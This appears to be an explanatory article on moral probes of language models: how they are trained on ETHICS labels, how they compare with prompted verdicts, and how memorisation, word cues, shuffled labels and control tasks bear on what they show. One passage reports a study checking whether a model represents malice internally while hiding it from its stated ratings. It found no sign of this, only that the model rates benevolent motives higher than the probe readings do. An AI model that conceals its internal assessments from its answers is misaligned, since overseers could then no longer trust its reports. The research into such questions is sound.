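# Do supervised moral probes read a language model or learn their training labels?

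## What is a moral probe, and when does it beat the model's own answers?

A moral probe is a small classifier that predicts human moral verdicts from the internal activity of a language model. To build one, researchers give the model a description of an act, for example "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", and record the numbers the model computes as it processes the sentence. They train the classifier to predict from those numbers whether people called the act wrong. Training the classifier does not change the language model. Researchers first used similar probes to study how networks represent grammar, and later applied them to truthfulness and ethics.

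Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained moral probes on six language models in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the probes reached 95% accuracy on questions about character and 84% on questions about well-being.

Asking a model how it judges an act is more direct than training a probe, but the answers alone are weak evidence. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may produce human-like moral answers by matching phrases from its training text, which they call "moral mimicry", and they look inside the model for something more organised. A probe that matches human verdicts more often than the model's answers do is not enough to show that the model holds moral knowledge missing from its answers.

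### From a sentence to a probe score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, call this list the hidden state and note that the model's answer comes from the last token's hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each hidden state contains 8,192 numbers. Because every layer can bring in information from earlier tokens, the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence, so researchers commonly use it as the probe's input.

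A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y = 1 means the label is "wrong", w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "wrong" when the probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when w·h + b is above zero.

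The usual procedure starts by freezing the model, so that nothing in it can adapt to the task. Researchers run every labelled scenario through it once, store the hidden states, and divide the examples into a part for training and a part for testing. On the training part they choose w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the label people chose. The term α‖w‖² penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives this formula for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and a moral probe can use the same formula with different labels. Researchers report the probe's accuracy on the test part.

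Researchers usually train probes at many layers. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer for each kind of moral question. Accuracy on questions about duties peaked early, at layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, while accuracy on everyday right and wrong kept rising in later layers. They chose linear probes because, they argue, if a weighted sum is enough to recover the label, the model already holds the information in a form that later layers could use, and the probe did not need a complex computation to work it out. A probe's success does not show that later layers actually use the information.

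For the sentence about the dog, suppose w·h + b is 2.2. The sigmoid turns this into 0.90, and the probe predicts "wrong". If the annotators also judged the act wrong, as most readers would, the prediction counts as correct. The procedure doesn't require asking the model to judge the act.

### Where the labels come from

The labels in much of this work come from ETHICS, a five-part benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*.

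| Part | What the label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act | feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog |
| Deontology | whether an excuse, or a duty that comes with a role, is reasonable | refusing to walk a dog that had a walk 30 minutes ago |
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | a house cleaner who claims to deserve a new car |
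| Virtue | whether a character trait fits the person described | "dishonest", for someone who knowingly leaves with too much change |
| Utilitarianism | which of two situations is more pleasant | biting into a sour apple or a sour laundry pod |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who had passed a qualification test. Hendrycks and colleagues asked them to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For the short commonsense items, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense items come from a Reddit forum whose users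 vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

These rules make the labels reliable but limit the benchmark to easy cases. A probe with 95% accuracy on ETHICS has matched the judgments of a fairly narrow group of people on questions they hardly disagree about.

Comparing scores across papers also requires care, because chance levels differ. For justice, deontology and virtue, Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got every item in a related group right, so random guessing earns 6 to 8%. Xu and colleagues turned each scenario into a choice between two options, so guessing earns 50%.

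### How researchers obtain the model's own verdict

A prompted verdict is the moral answer a model gives when asked. Researchers collect it either as generated text or by comparing probabilities. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) uses generated text. The researchers prompt the model for four steps of reasoning followed by a final answer, then grade the answer.

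The other route needs no generated text. Liga and colleagues give a model the fragment "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and check whether "justified" or "wrong" is the likelier next word. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, recast ETHICS items as claims. They follow the sentence about the dog with the claim "What I did was clearly wrong", and then an opening that the model has to complete with "True" or "False". If "True" is the likelier completion, the model's verdict is "wrong", and researchers score it against the same human label they would use to score the probe's prediction.

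Prompted accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Across six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, Huang and colleagues measured 60.8% accuracy with the four-step format and 53.8% when the models answered freely. Adding examples can have a much larger effect. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 scored 58.8% on the deontology part of ETHICS with only the question in the prompt, and 94.0% with 32 solved examples added. Because the model was the same in both runs, 58.8% cannot be the limit of its ability.

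The prompt's wording can also change which question the model answers. One prompt in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks whether "the typical American" would think that a story's author did the right thing. That is close to what the ETHICS labels record, but it asks the model to predict American opinion rather than give its own verdict.

Even a good prompt can give a misleading score if the cut-off between the two answers is in the wrong place. Suppose a model puts 30% of its probability on "True" whenever an act is wrong and 10% whenever it is not, with the rest on "False". With a cut-off of 50%, it always answers "False" and is right half of the time on a balanced test set. Lowering the cut-off to 20% makes every answer correct, without using the model's hidden states.

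Something similar seems to happen with factual questions. Earlier work measured a 40% relative gap between what internal scores and output probabilities reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces most of the gap in its own tests to a misplaced threshold, which researchers can correct without access to the model's internals. Another remedy is a score that needs no threshold. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) takes the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" and measures how often it is higher for a positive example than for a negative one.

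### Published comparisons

The original ETHICS paper compared classifiers trained on moral labels with a model that was only prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, updating all the weights on the labelled examples, so these classifiers were not probes. On commonsense morality, BERT-base, a small model by present standards, reached 86.5% after fine-tuning on about 14,000 items. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached 73.3% from a few examples in its prompt.

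The order reversed on a harder test set, where GPT-3 scored 66.0% and BERT-base scored 48.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered that set to remove misleading cues. Such filtering tends to keep the items that trained classifiers get wrong, so part of BERT-base's drop comes from how the set was built. Even so, BERT-base's 13-point lead on the ordinary test is poor evidence that it understood morality better, and we should be equally cautious when a probe outscores a prompt.

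The advantage of training on labels also depends on which model does the answering. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, before any chatbot training, answered only 65% of commonsense items correctly when asked directly, which leaves a probe plenty of room to do better. Larger models leave less room for improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that five examples in the prompt brought the largest models close to fine-tuned accuracy on many of the seven language tasks it tested. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 scored 93.9% on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS with no examples. That is ten points above the probe of Xu and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B, though the models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

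A more closely matched case comes from Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, who took a probe reading and an answer from one model at the same point of the same prompt. Their model was Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. It read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and who may report him. It then rated the doctor's motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They put both readings on a common scale, where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level of texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the results were these:

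| Motive | Probe reading | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Wu and Shi considered whether the model represents malice but keeps it out of its ratings. They found no sign of this. For self-interest and intent to harm, the difference between the probes' readings and the model's ratings was within the margin of error. The clear gaps were for the two benevolent motives, where the model's ratings were higher than the probes' readings.

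Some probes worked less well than others, however. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that made the doctor and his colleague rivals for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe reading rose by only 0.03, with a wide margin of error. Wu and Shi also measured motives on a scale and did not score verdicts against moral labels, so their study cannot show whether the probes or the model's own answers are more accurate.

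### Two readings of a gap

Suppose a probe agrees with the human labels on 90% of a test set, while the same model's answers, given a sensible prompt and a fair cut-off, agree on 75%. One explanation is that the model computes a verdict on the act in its hidden state, but something between there and the output, perhaps an effect of the training that made the model a polite assistant, keeps that verdict out of its answers. On this explanation, the probe measures a verdict that was already in the model.

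The other explanation is that the probe learned its training labels. Hidden states contain a lot of information about a text, and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may find a rule that predicts the annotators' labels from that information, whether or not the model computed a moral judgment. In that case, the extra 15 points come from the probe's training data, which the prompted model was not given.

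Both explanations are possible for factual questions too, but there researchers can check the labels independently. The answer to a sum does not depend on who labelled it, and anyone can work out new sums to test a probe that is supposed to track truth. For moral questions, human labels are usually the only standard available, so researchers train the probe on them and then use them to grade both the probe and the model.

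This makes a shortfall in the model's answers hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues had annotators in India judge the commonsense test items, and the annotators' verdicts matched the labels 93.9% of the time. In the remaining 6.1% of cases, some annotators presumably made slips and others disagreed with the labels, rather than secretly agreeing and failing to say so. The same may be true of a model whose answers depart from the labels. A probe could still close the gap, because it is trained to match the labels.

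## How can a probe score well when the model has made no moral judgment?

A probe trained on human labels can score well in at least three ways without the model making a moral judgment. The probe could memorise its training examples, exploit words that correlate with the labels, or combine non-moral facts about a scenario into a verdict that the model never forms. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the same worry about grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a probe that predicts grammatical labels accurately does so because the model's representation encodes grammar or because the probe has "just learned the task".

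### The circularity argument

For moral probes, the worry can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers train the probe on human moral labels.
2. They grade both the probe and the model's answers against labels from the same source.
3. The model's hidden states contain features that go with those labels but are not moral verdicts.
4. Training can turn such features into an accurate predictor of the labels.

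If all four hold, a probe can match the labels more often than the model's answers do, even though the model has made no moral judgment.

Premise 1 is true of any supervised probe by definition. Premise 2 is true of the usual work on ETHICS, where training and test items come from the same collection. Using new graders would change little, because the annotators in India agreed with most of the commonsense labels. A probe that had learned only the original labels would therefore score well against their verdicts too.

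*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) provides some direct evidence for premise 3. It reports an earlier result from the same series of papers, in which linear probes could separate moral from neutral text at the earliest layer of the open model OLMo-2. The model has done very little processing at that point, so the probes were probably detecting the text's topic. In a collection where most of the "not wrong" items describe ordinary chores, the topic alone would help predict the label.

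Premise 4 needs the most support, and memorisation, word cues and combined facts each support it to a different degree.

The reasoning is circular only when someone trains a probe on the labels and then treats its agreement with them as evidence of moral judgments the model had already made. If hidden states predict the labels of new scenarios, that is still a real finding about the hidden states.

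### Memorising the training examples

In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the constant b. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a classifier of this kind can reproduce without error. For n points and d adjustable numbers, the count is

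L(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summing over k from 0 to d − 1

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, with no accidental alignments. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a flat boundary that produces a given labelling of the first n points can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable number, so L(n, d − 1) labellings give two, as many as a classifier with one fewer adjustable number could produce. Hence L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum above.

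When n is no larger than d, the sum equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points, including a random one. With 8,194 points, it can fit exactly half of all labellings. A probe on the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B can fit almost every labelling of 14,000 points, about the number of commonsense training items in ETHICS.

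Real hidden states may be harder to fit, because they tend to cluster and the penalty on large weights discourages extreme solutions. Even so, perfect accuracy on a few thousand training scenarios shows nothing about morality or the model.

Memorisation alone does not explain high accuracy on held-out scenarios. Cover also studied when training labels determine how a linear classifier must classify a new point. With 4,096 or fewer training points in 4,096 dimensions, they never do. Some boundaries that fit all the training labels put the new point on one side, and others that fit equally well put it on the other. A probe that had only memorised its training labels would therefore get about half of a balanced test set right. The high test scores that Xu and colleagues measured require some regularity shared by the training and test items.

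This reasoning fails if the test set contains near-copies of training items, because a probe that memorized the original will also label the copy correctly. Researchers can avoid this by putting all items from the same scenario in either the training set or the test set. Huang and colleagues did so when they trained probes on several reasoning steps from each of 500 scenarios.

### Words that go with the labels

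The pattern that the training and test items share need not be moral. People may use words like "stole" or "lied" more often when writing clear cases of wrongdoing than when writing the harmless counterparts. Hidden states carry information about which words a text contains, so a probe can learn to rely on these words.

Suppose 40% of the scenarios contain a word that predicts the right label nine times out of ten. A probe that relied on these words and guessed on the remaining scenarios would score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. If 80% of the scenarios did, the score would be 82%. Weaker cues can also help, because a weighted sum can combine dozens of them.

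Testing on held-out scenarios does not prevent this. The same people wrote the test items under the same instructions, so the words that predict the labels in training usually predict them in testing too. The probe has learned a pattern that holds across the dataset, but it would fail on a theft that the narrator describes in innocent language. Xu and colleagues found signs that their moral probes depend partly on wording.

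### Combining facts into a verdict

A probe could also take morally relevant facts from a hidden state and compute the verdict itself. Suppose the hidden state records whether a scenario involves harm (h) and an excuse (e). Let h be 1 if the act harms someone and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 if the text gives a reason that would excuse the act and 0 otherwise. The annotators call an act wrong only when there is harm and no excuse.

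| Scenario | h | e | h − e | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I washed my neighbour's window | 0 | 0 | 0 | not wrong |
| I washed my neighbour's window because she asked me to | 0 | 1 | −1 | not wrong |
| I smashed my neighbour's window | 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| I smashed my neighbour's window to get her out of a fire | 1 | 1 | 0 | not wrong |

The rule "wrong if h − e > 0.5" classifies all four cases correctly, although neither h (harm) nor e (excuse) is a verdict. A classifier that used only one of them would get three cases right. Smashing a window damages it whether or not the house is on fire, so a classifier that used only harm would label the rescue wrong. One that used only the absence of an excuse would label washing the window wrong. The probe itself does the subtraction that produces the verdict.

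A linear probe can do this easily. Suppose the model stores harm along one direction u in the hidden state and excuse along another direction v, so that the hidden state is

x = h·u + e·v + everything else

If u and v have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, the weights w = u − v give w·x = h − e, and b = −0.5 sets the cut-off. Training produces weights like these because they reduce the error on the labels, whether or not the model performs the same subtraction anywhere.

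Held-out scenarios don't expose this, because the rule is correct for them too. Rewording the scenarios wouldn't expose it either, as long as the harm and the excuse stay the same.

The example also shows a gap in Xu and colleagues' argument for linear probes, which takes a linear probe's success as a sign that the model has already done the necessary computation. In the table, a linear probe makes no mistakes even though the model has only separated harm from excuse.

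Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar in a grammar probe with one hidden layer, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe. The probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. They hypothesize that it picked up the plural ending and the proper name separately and then combined them, which they thought a linear probe was less able to do. The window example doesn't need this flexibility, because a single subtraction is enough.

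Linear probes have a limit that could be useful for testing moral probes. Two yes-or-no facts give four cases, which people could label in 16 ways. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can fit 14of these labellings. It cannot fit the two that depend only on whether the facts match.

Suppose a narrator has promised either to attend a meeting or to stay away, and then either attends or stays away. She has broken her promise if the act doesn't match it. A linear probe given only those two facts, the promise and the act, could classify at most three of the four cases correctly. If a probe got all four right on scenarios without telltale words, the hidden state would have to contain the result of comparing the promise with the act. That result would be closer to a verdict than the two separate facts are, but detecting a mismatch is not yet a moral judgment.

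Representing harm and excuse is not trivial, since the model has to infer, for example, that a fire excuses breaking a window. But if it goes no further, it has not formed a verdict that could be left out of its answers.

### Why "the information is there" is a weak claim

A probe cannot create information, so whatever it predicts must have been in the hidden state. This reply to the circularity argument is correct but proves very little, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) showed for grammar.

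They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be the label, S the text and R the hidden state. The information that the hidden state holds about the label is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label at the start and H(T | R) is what remains for someone who knows the hidden state. If half of the scenarios are labelled "wrong", H(T) is one bit.

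The model computes R from S and from nothing else about the scenario. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that processing can lose information about the label but never add any:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

If reading the text removes 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the annotators' labels, reading the activations that the text produces at any layer of any model cannot remove more.

Pimentel and colleagues also show that the two sides are equal if different sentences always produce different hidden states, an assumption they considered mild. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that the assumption almost surely holds for the last token's hidden state in standard decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no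 two alike.

The proof applies to models with random weights as well as trained ones. By this measure, an untrained network holds as much information about the wrongness of an act as a trained one does, and so does a text file containing the scenario. The presence of this information in the hidden state is therefore not evidence that the model has learned any ethics.

The model's outputs may also contain everything the text reveals about the label. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. If the extension is right, a probe's advantage over the model's answers would have to come from how easily someone can extract the moral information, not from information that the full set of probabilities lacks.

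Pimentel and colleagues go further and call Hewitt and Liang's question a "false dichotomy". Their reasoning starts from the fact that any probe gives a lower limit on the information in the hidden state:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H_q(T | R) measures how badly the probe q predicts the labels. A better probe raises the limit and brings it closer to the true value. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. On this view, if a probe learns the task from hidden states, then the hidden states contain information about the task, and there is no further distinction to draw.

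This is right about mutual information, but to say that a model has hidden moral knowledge is to make a claim about what the model has worked out, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations. A perfect moral probe would likewise measure how far the text of a scenario determines the annotators' verdicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this confusion as a general error, in which researchers show they can decode a concept from a network and then report that the network computes it.

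### Ease of extraction

Defenders of linear probes can answer that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. Huang and colleagues take this view and write that linear probes test whether information is "explicit", not merely "recoverable".

The time needed to extract information from hidden states can depend heavily on the method. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that hidden states determine the input text, but that computing the text efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues used a guided search to recover 20-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order, with the same information, also recovered every prompt but took more than an hour.

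Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing can also be understood in terms of how easily information can be extracted, and their own measurements show why this matters. They estimated how much BERT's hidden states reveal about a word's part of speech, and compared this with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In six of eleven languages, BERT's estimate was no higher than fastText's. Since BERT's hidden state identifies the word, it must hold at least as much information as fastText's numbers for that word. The limited training data had made BERT's information harder to extract.

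They also point out that nobody had a satisfactory measure of ease. Counting a probe's layers doesn't work, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if that layer is large enough.

The reply has some force for moral probes. A weighted sum of the letters in a scenario, each coded as a number, would presumably predict the label little better than chance. If a weighted sum of the hidden state predicts it well, the model has probably done some useful processing. But the model could have represented only harm and excuse, and the probe could have combined them to predict the label. Easy extraction shows that the model represents information closely related to the label, but not whether it has made the moral judgment itself.

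### When labels only identify a direction

Even if a model does compute a verdict and store it along some direction in its hidden state, researchers would still need labels to find it, because they couldn't tell from a list of 4,096 numbers which combination is the verdict. Similarly, a mechanic who finds an unmarked fuel gauge has to compare it with a known amount of fuel before she can read it. Moral labels could help researchers read a verdict the model had already computed, without creating that verdict.

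If a probe only has to pick out a feature the model already has, a few labels might be enough. In the ideal case, each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, so ten labels could identify one yes-or-no feature among about a thousand. Learning a complicated rule from scratch should take many more. Hewitt and Liang found a similar difference when they trained probes to label parts of speech. They compared this task with one in which each word had a fixed random label. Training on fewer sentences widened the gap in accuracy between the two tasks, which they call selectivity, and lowered accuracy on the real task only slightly. Accuracy fell substantially on a harder real task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically.

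A probe's success with few labels is therefore evidence against memorisation and against long lists of word cues. It is much weaker evidence against the rule h − e, because that rule combines only two features and a probe could also learn it from a small sample.

In the window example, the model "already has" the direction u − v in the sense that the direction exists in the hidden state, whether or not the model ever uses it. Any direction a linear probe finds exists in this sense. The defence of supervision also requires the model itself to have combined the relevant facts into one quantity, so that the labels only show where it is.

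Testing the probe on a different kind of wrong would help to tell the two apart. A researcher could train it only on scenarios about physical harm and test it on wrongs that hurt nobody, such as reading a friend's diary without ever being found out. A probe that tracks a general verdict should also work on the new cases, while one that tracks h − e would classify reading the diary as "not wrong".

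Published transfer results are mixed. Xu and colleagues tested their Llama-3.3-70B probes on other parts of ETHICS. The probe trained on duties scored 67% on character, but the one trained on everyday right and wrong scored only 51% on justice, barely above chance. The low justice score is evidence against all the probes reading a single verdict direction, but it isn't decisive, because the justice items are about whether a reason is acceptable rather than whether an act is wrong.

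Researchers could also train a second probe on labels from a moral code that few people hold, for example one in which no excuse counts. In the window example, the rule "wrong if h > 0.5" fits this code perfectly. If the second probe learned the strict code as accurately as the first learned the annotators' code, and from as few examples, the labels would determine the probe's verdicts. If the annotators' code were much easier to learn, that would suggest the model's processing already favours it.

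Two further tests examine the model more directly. Researchers can change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the model's moral answers change to match. They can also search for the direction without using moral labels. If this search found the same direction as the probe, the labels could not have produced that direction.

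## What do shuffled labels and control tasks rule out?

The easiest check on a probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels. Researchers keep the hidden states as they are, randomly reassign the human verdicts among the training scenarios, and fit a new probe with the same settings. The new probe's accuracy on held-out scenarios is the shuffled-label baseline. If the original probe scores 84% and the shuffled one 50%, the gap does not show that the original found moral content, because a probe that relied only on words such as "stole" would produce the same kind of gap.

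### Shuffling labels across examples

Shuffled training labels have no connection with what happens in the scenarios, so whatever rule the probe learns from them is unrelated to the true verdicts on new scenarios. Suppose a share p of the test scenarios has the label "wrong", and the shuffled probe predicts "wrong" for a share q of them. Its expected accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

On a balanced test set, a probe trained on shuffled labels has an expected accuracy of 50%, however often it predicts each label. On an unbalanced set, the baseline can be higher. If 70% of the test items are labeled "wrong", a shuffled probe that always predicts "wrong" scores 70%.

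Measured baselines are consistent with the formula. In the three artificial sequence tasks in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe using only a symbol's position in the sequence would score about 50%, 24% and 18%. Probes trained on shuffled labels were within about a quarter of a percentage point of those figures on average, while probes trained on the real labels scored 94% or more.

In the earlier example, 80% of the scenarios contained a telltale word, and a probe that relied only on those words scored 82%. With shuffled labels it would score 50%, so it passes the check by 32 points even though it has no information about morality beyond a word list.

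A study of geography shows the same weakness in real data. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border from the representations of their names. They shuffled the targets ten times and averaged the results. The shuffled probes scored between 49% and 52% for all six models, so subtracting their scores from the plain accuracies gave almost no information beyond the accuracies themselves. The gap between plain and shuffled accuracy was 37 points for the large version of BERT and 36 for Word2Vec, an older method that, like fastText, ignores context. The comparison with shuffled labels therefore could not show whether BERT's processing of the sentence had contributed anything.

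Shuffling the labels tests the hypothesis that the hidden states and the labels are unrelated. For moral scenarios that hypothesis is false, because the hidden states encode the text and the text predicts the verdict. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses shuffled labels only to check that the labels and hidden states are associated, and trains a classifier on the scenario's text to measure how well the surface wording predicts the verdict.

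Shuffling is more useful for finding faults in the experiment. Researchers often report the layer where their probe did best, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. If they pick the layer by its score on the test set, part of that score is luck. On 200 balanced test scenarios, a probe with no skill averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 80 such probes would average 58 or 59% if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the inflation should be smaller. Researchers can measure it by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled labels.

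Shuffling can also expose leakage, such as near-copies of training scenarios in the test set, if each scenario and its copies keep a common label. A probe that memorised the training labels then scores above chance on the copies, which reveals the leak. If researchers instead shuffle the labels one scenario at a time, a scenario and its copy no longer reliably share a label, so the baseline stays at 50% and the leak goes unnoticed.

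### Control tasks for words

A probe can fit shuffled labels perfectly on its training data, but nothing it memorises there helps with new examples. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang designed a random task on which memorising does help at test time, which they called a control task.

Their main example uses part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. To build the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word in the data. Every occurrence of a word carries the same tag, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context. "Dog", for example, might always have the tag for a past-tense verb. The control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real one, and a similar mix of labels because they drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Because the tags are random,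 grammar doesn't help predict them. A probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and recall the tag assigned to it.

The best possible score depends on how many words recur. If a share s of the test words also occurs in training, and guessing earns c, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)c

Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and took the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

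They used hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and nearly 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe and a network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on real grammar, but they differed greatly on the random tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
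| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network could learn thousands of arbitrary pairings of words and tags almost as well as it learned grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and 12 points on the random one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not help prevent this memorisation. This is likely because dropout is meant to stop a network from learning patterns that fail on new data, and a memorised tag for "dog" still works on new sentences.

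Control accuracy shows what a probe can do, not how it does the real task. The network's 92.8% shows that it could have tagged real sentences by remembering words, but not that it did. Similarly, the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that 26 of its 97.2 points came from grammar in the hidden states. It is safer to conclude only that the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about ELMo than the network's, since the linear probe did as well on the real task with much less capacity for memorising.

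Choosing the most selective probe can mean missing information in the model. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding which word each word depends on. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang infer that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

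Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective there (26.0 against 31.4), so which layer seems to represent grammar better depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use a word's identity as a shortcut to its tag. An untrained network showed the same pattern more strongly. Moral probes could use a similar shortcut wherever a layer makes a verb such as "stole" easy to identify.

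### A control task for moral scenarios

Hewitt and Liang's design works because words recur, whereas a moral dataset normally contains each scenario once. If researchers gave every scenario its own random verdict, no test scenario would have occurred in training, so the share s would be zero and the ceiling would fall to c, the score for guessing. This control task would be equivalent to shuffling the labels. A probe with 95% accuracy on a balanced test set would then have a "selectivity" of 45 points, whatever it relied on.

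Papers don't always use different names for the two methods. Liétard and colleagues call their shuffle a control task and the resulting gap selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends reporting control-task baselines, but it defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which covers both methods. When a paper on moral probes reports high selectivity, the reader needs to check whether the probe could have learned anything from the random task's training set that would help on its test set.

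Xu and colleagues chose not to use control tasks. They set three conditions in advance that their results had to meet, including that the patterns appear in different families of models. This condition guards against a quirk of one model, but it gives little protection against a word cue in ETHICS, because every model receives the same words.

A moral control task needs some part of a scenario that recurs, and the main action verb is a natural candidate. Researchers could build one as follows:

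1. Find the main verb of each scenario, such as "stole", "told" or "borrowed", and keep the verbs that occur in many scenarios.
2. Divide the scenarios so that every verb occurs in both the training set and the test set.
3. Draw one random verdict for each verb, and give it to every scenario with that verb. "Stole" might become "not wrong" throughout, and "watered" might become "wrong".
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with these verdicts, and subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the human verdicts.
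5. Repeat with fresh random verdicts and average, because a single draw may happen to resemble the human ones.

Suppose there are 200 verbs with 20 scenarios each, 16 for training and 4 for testing. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Probe (invented results) | Human verdicts | Random verdict per verb | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| One hidden layer | 86% | 81% | 5 |

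The network with a hidden layer is two points more accurate than the linear probe, but it could have learned a separate verdict for almost every verb. The linear probe was much worse at learning verdicts verb by verb, so memorisation is a less plausible explanation for its 84% accuracy.

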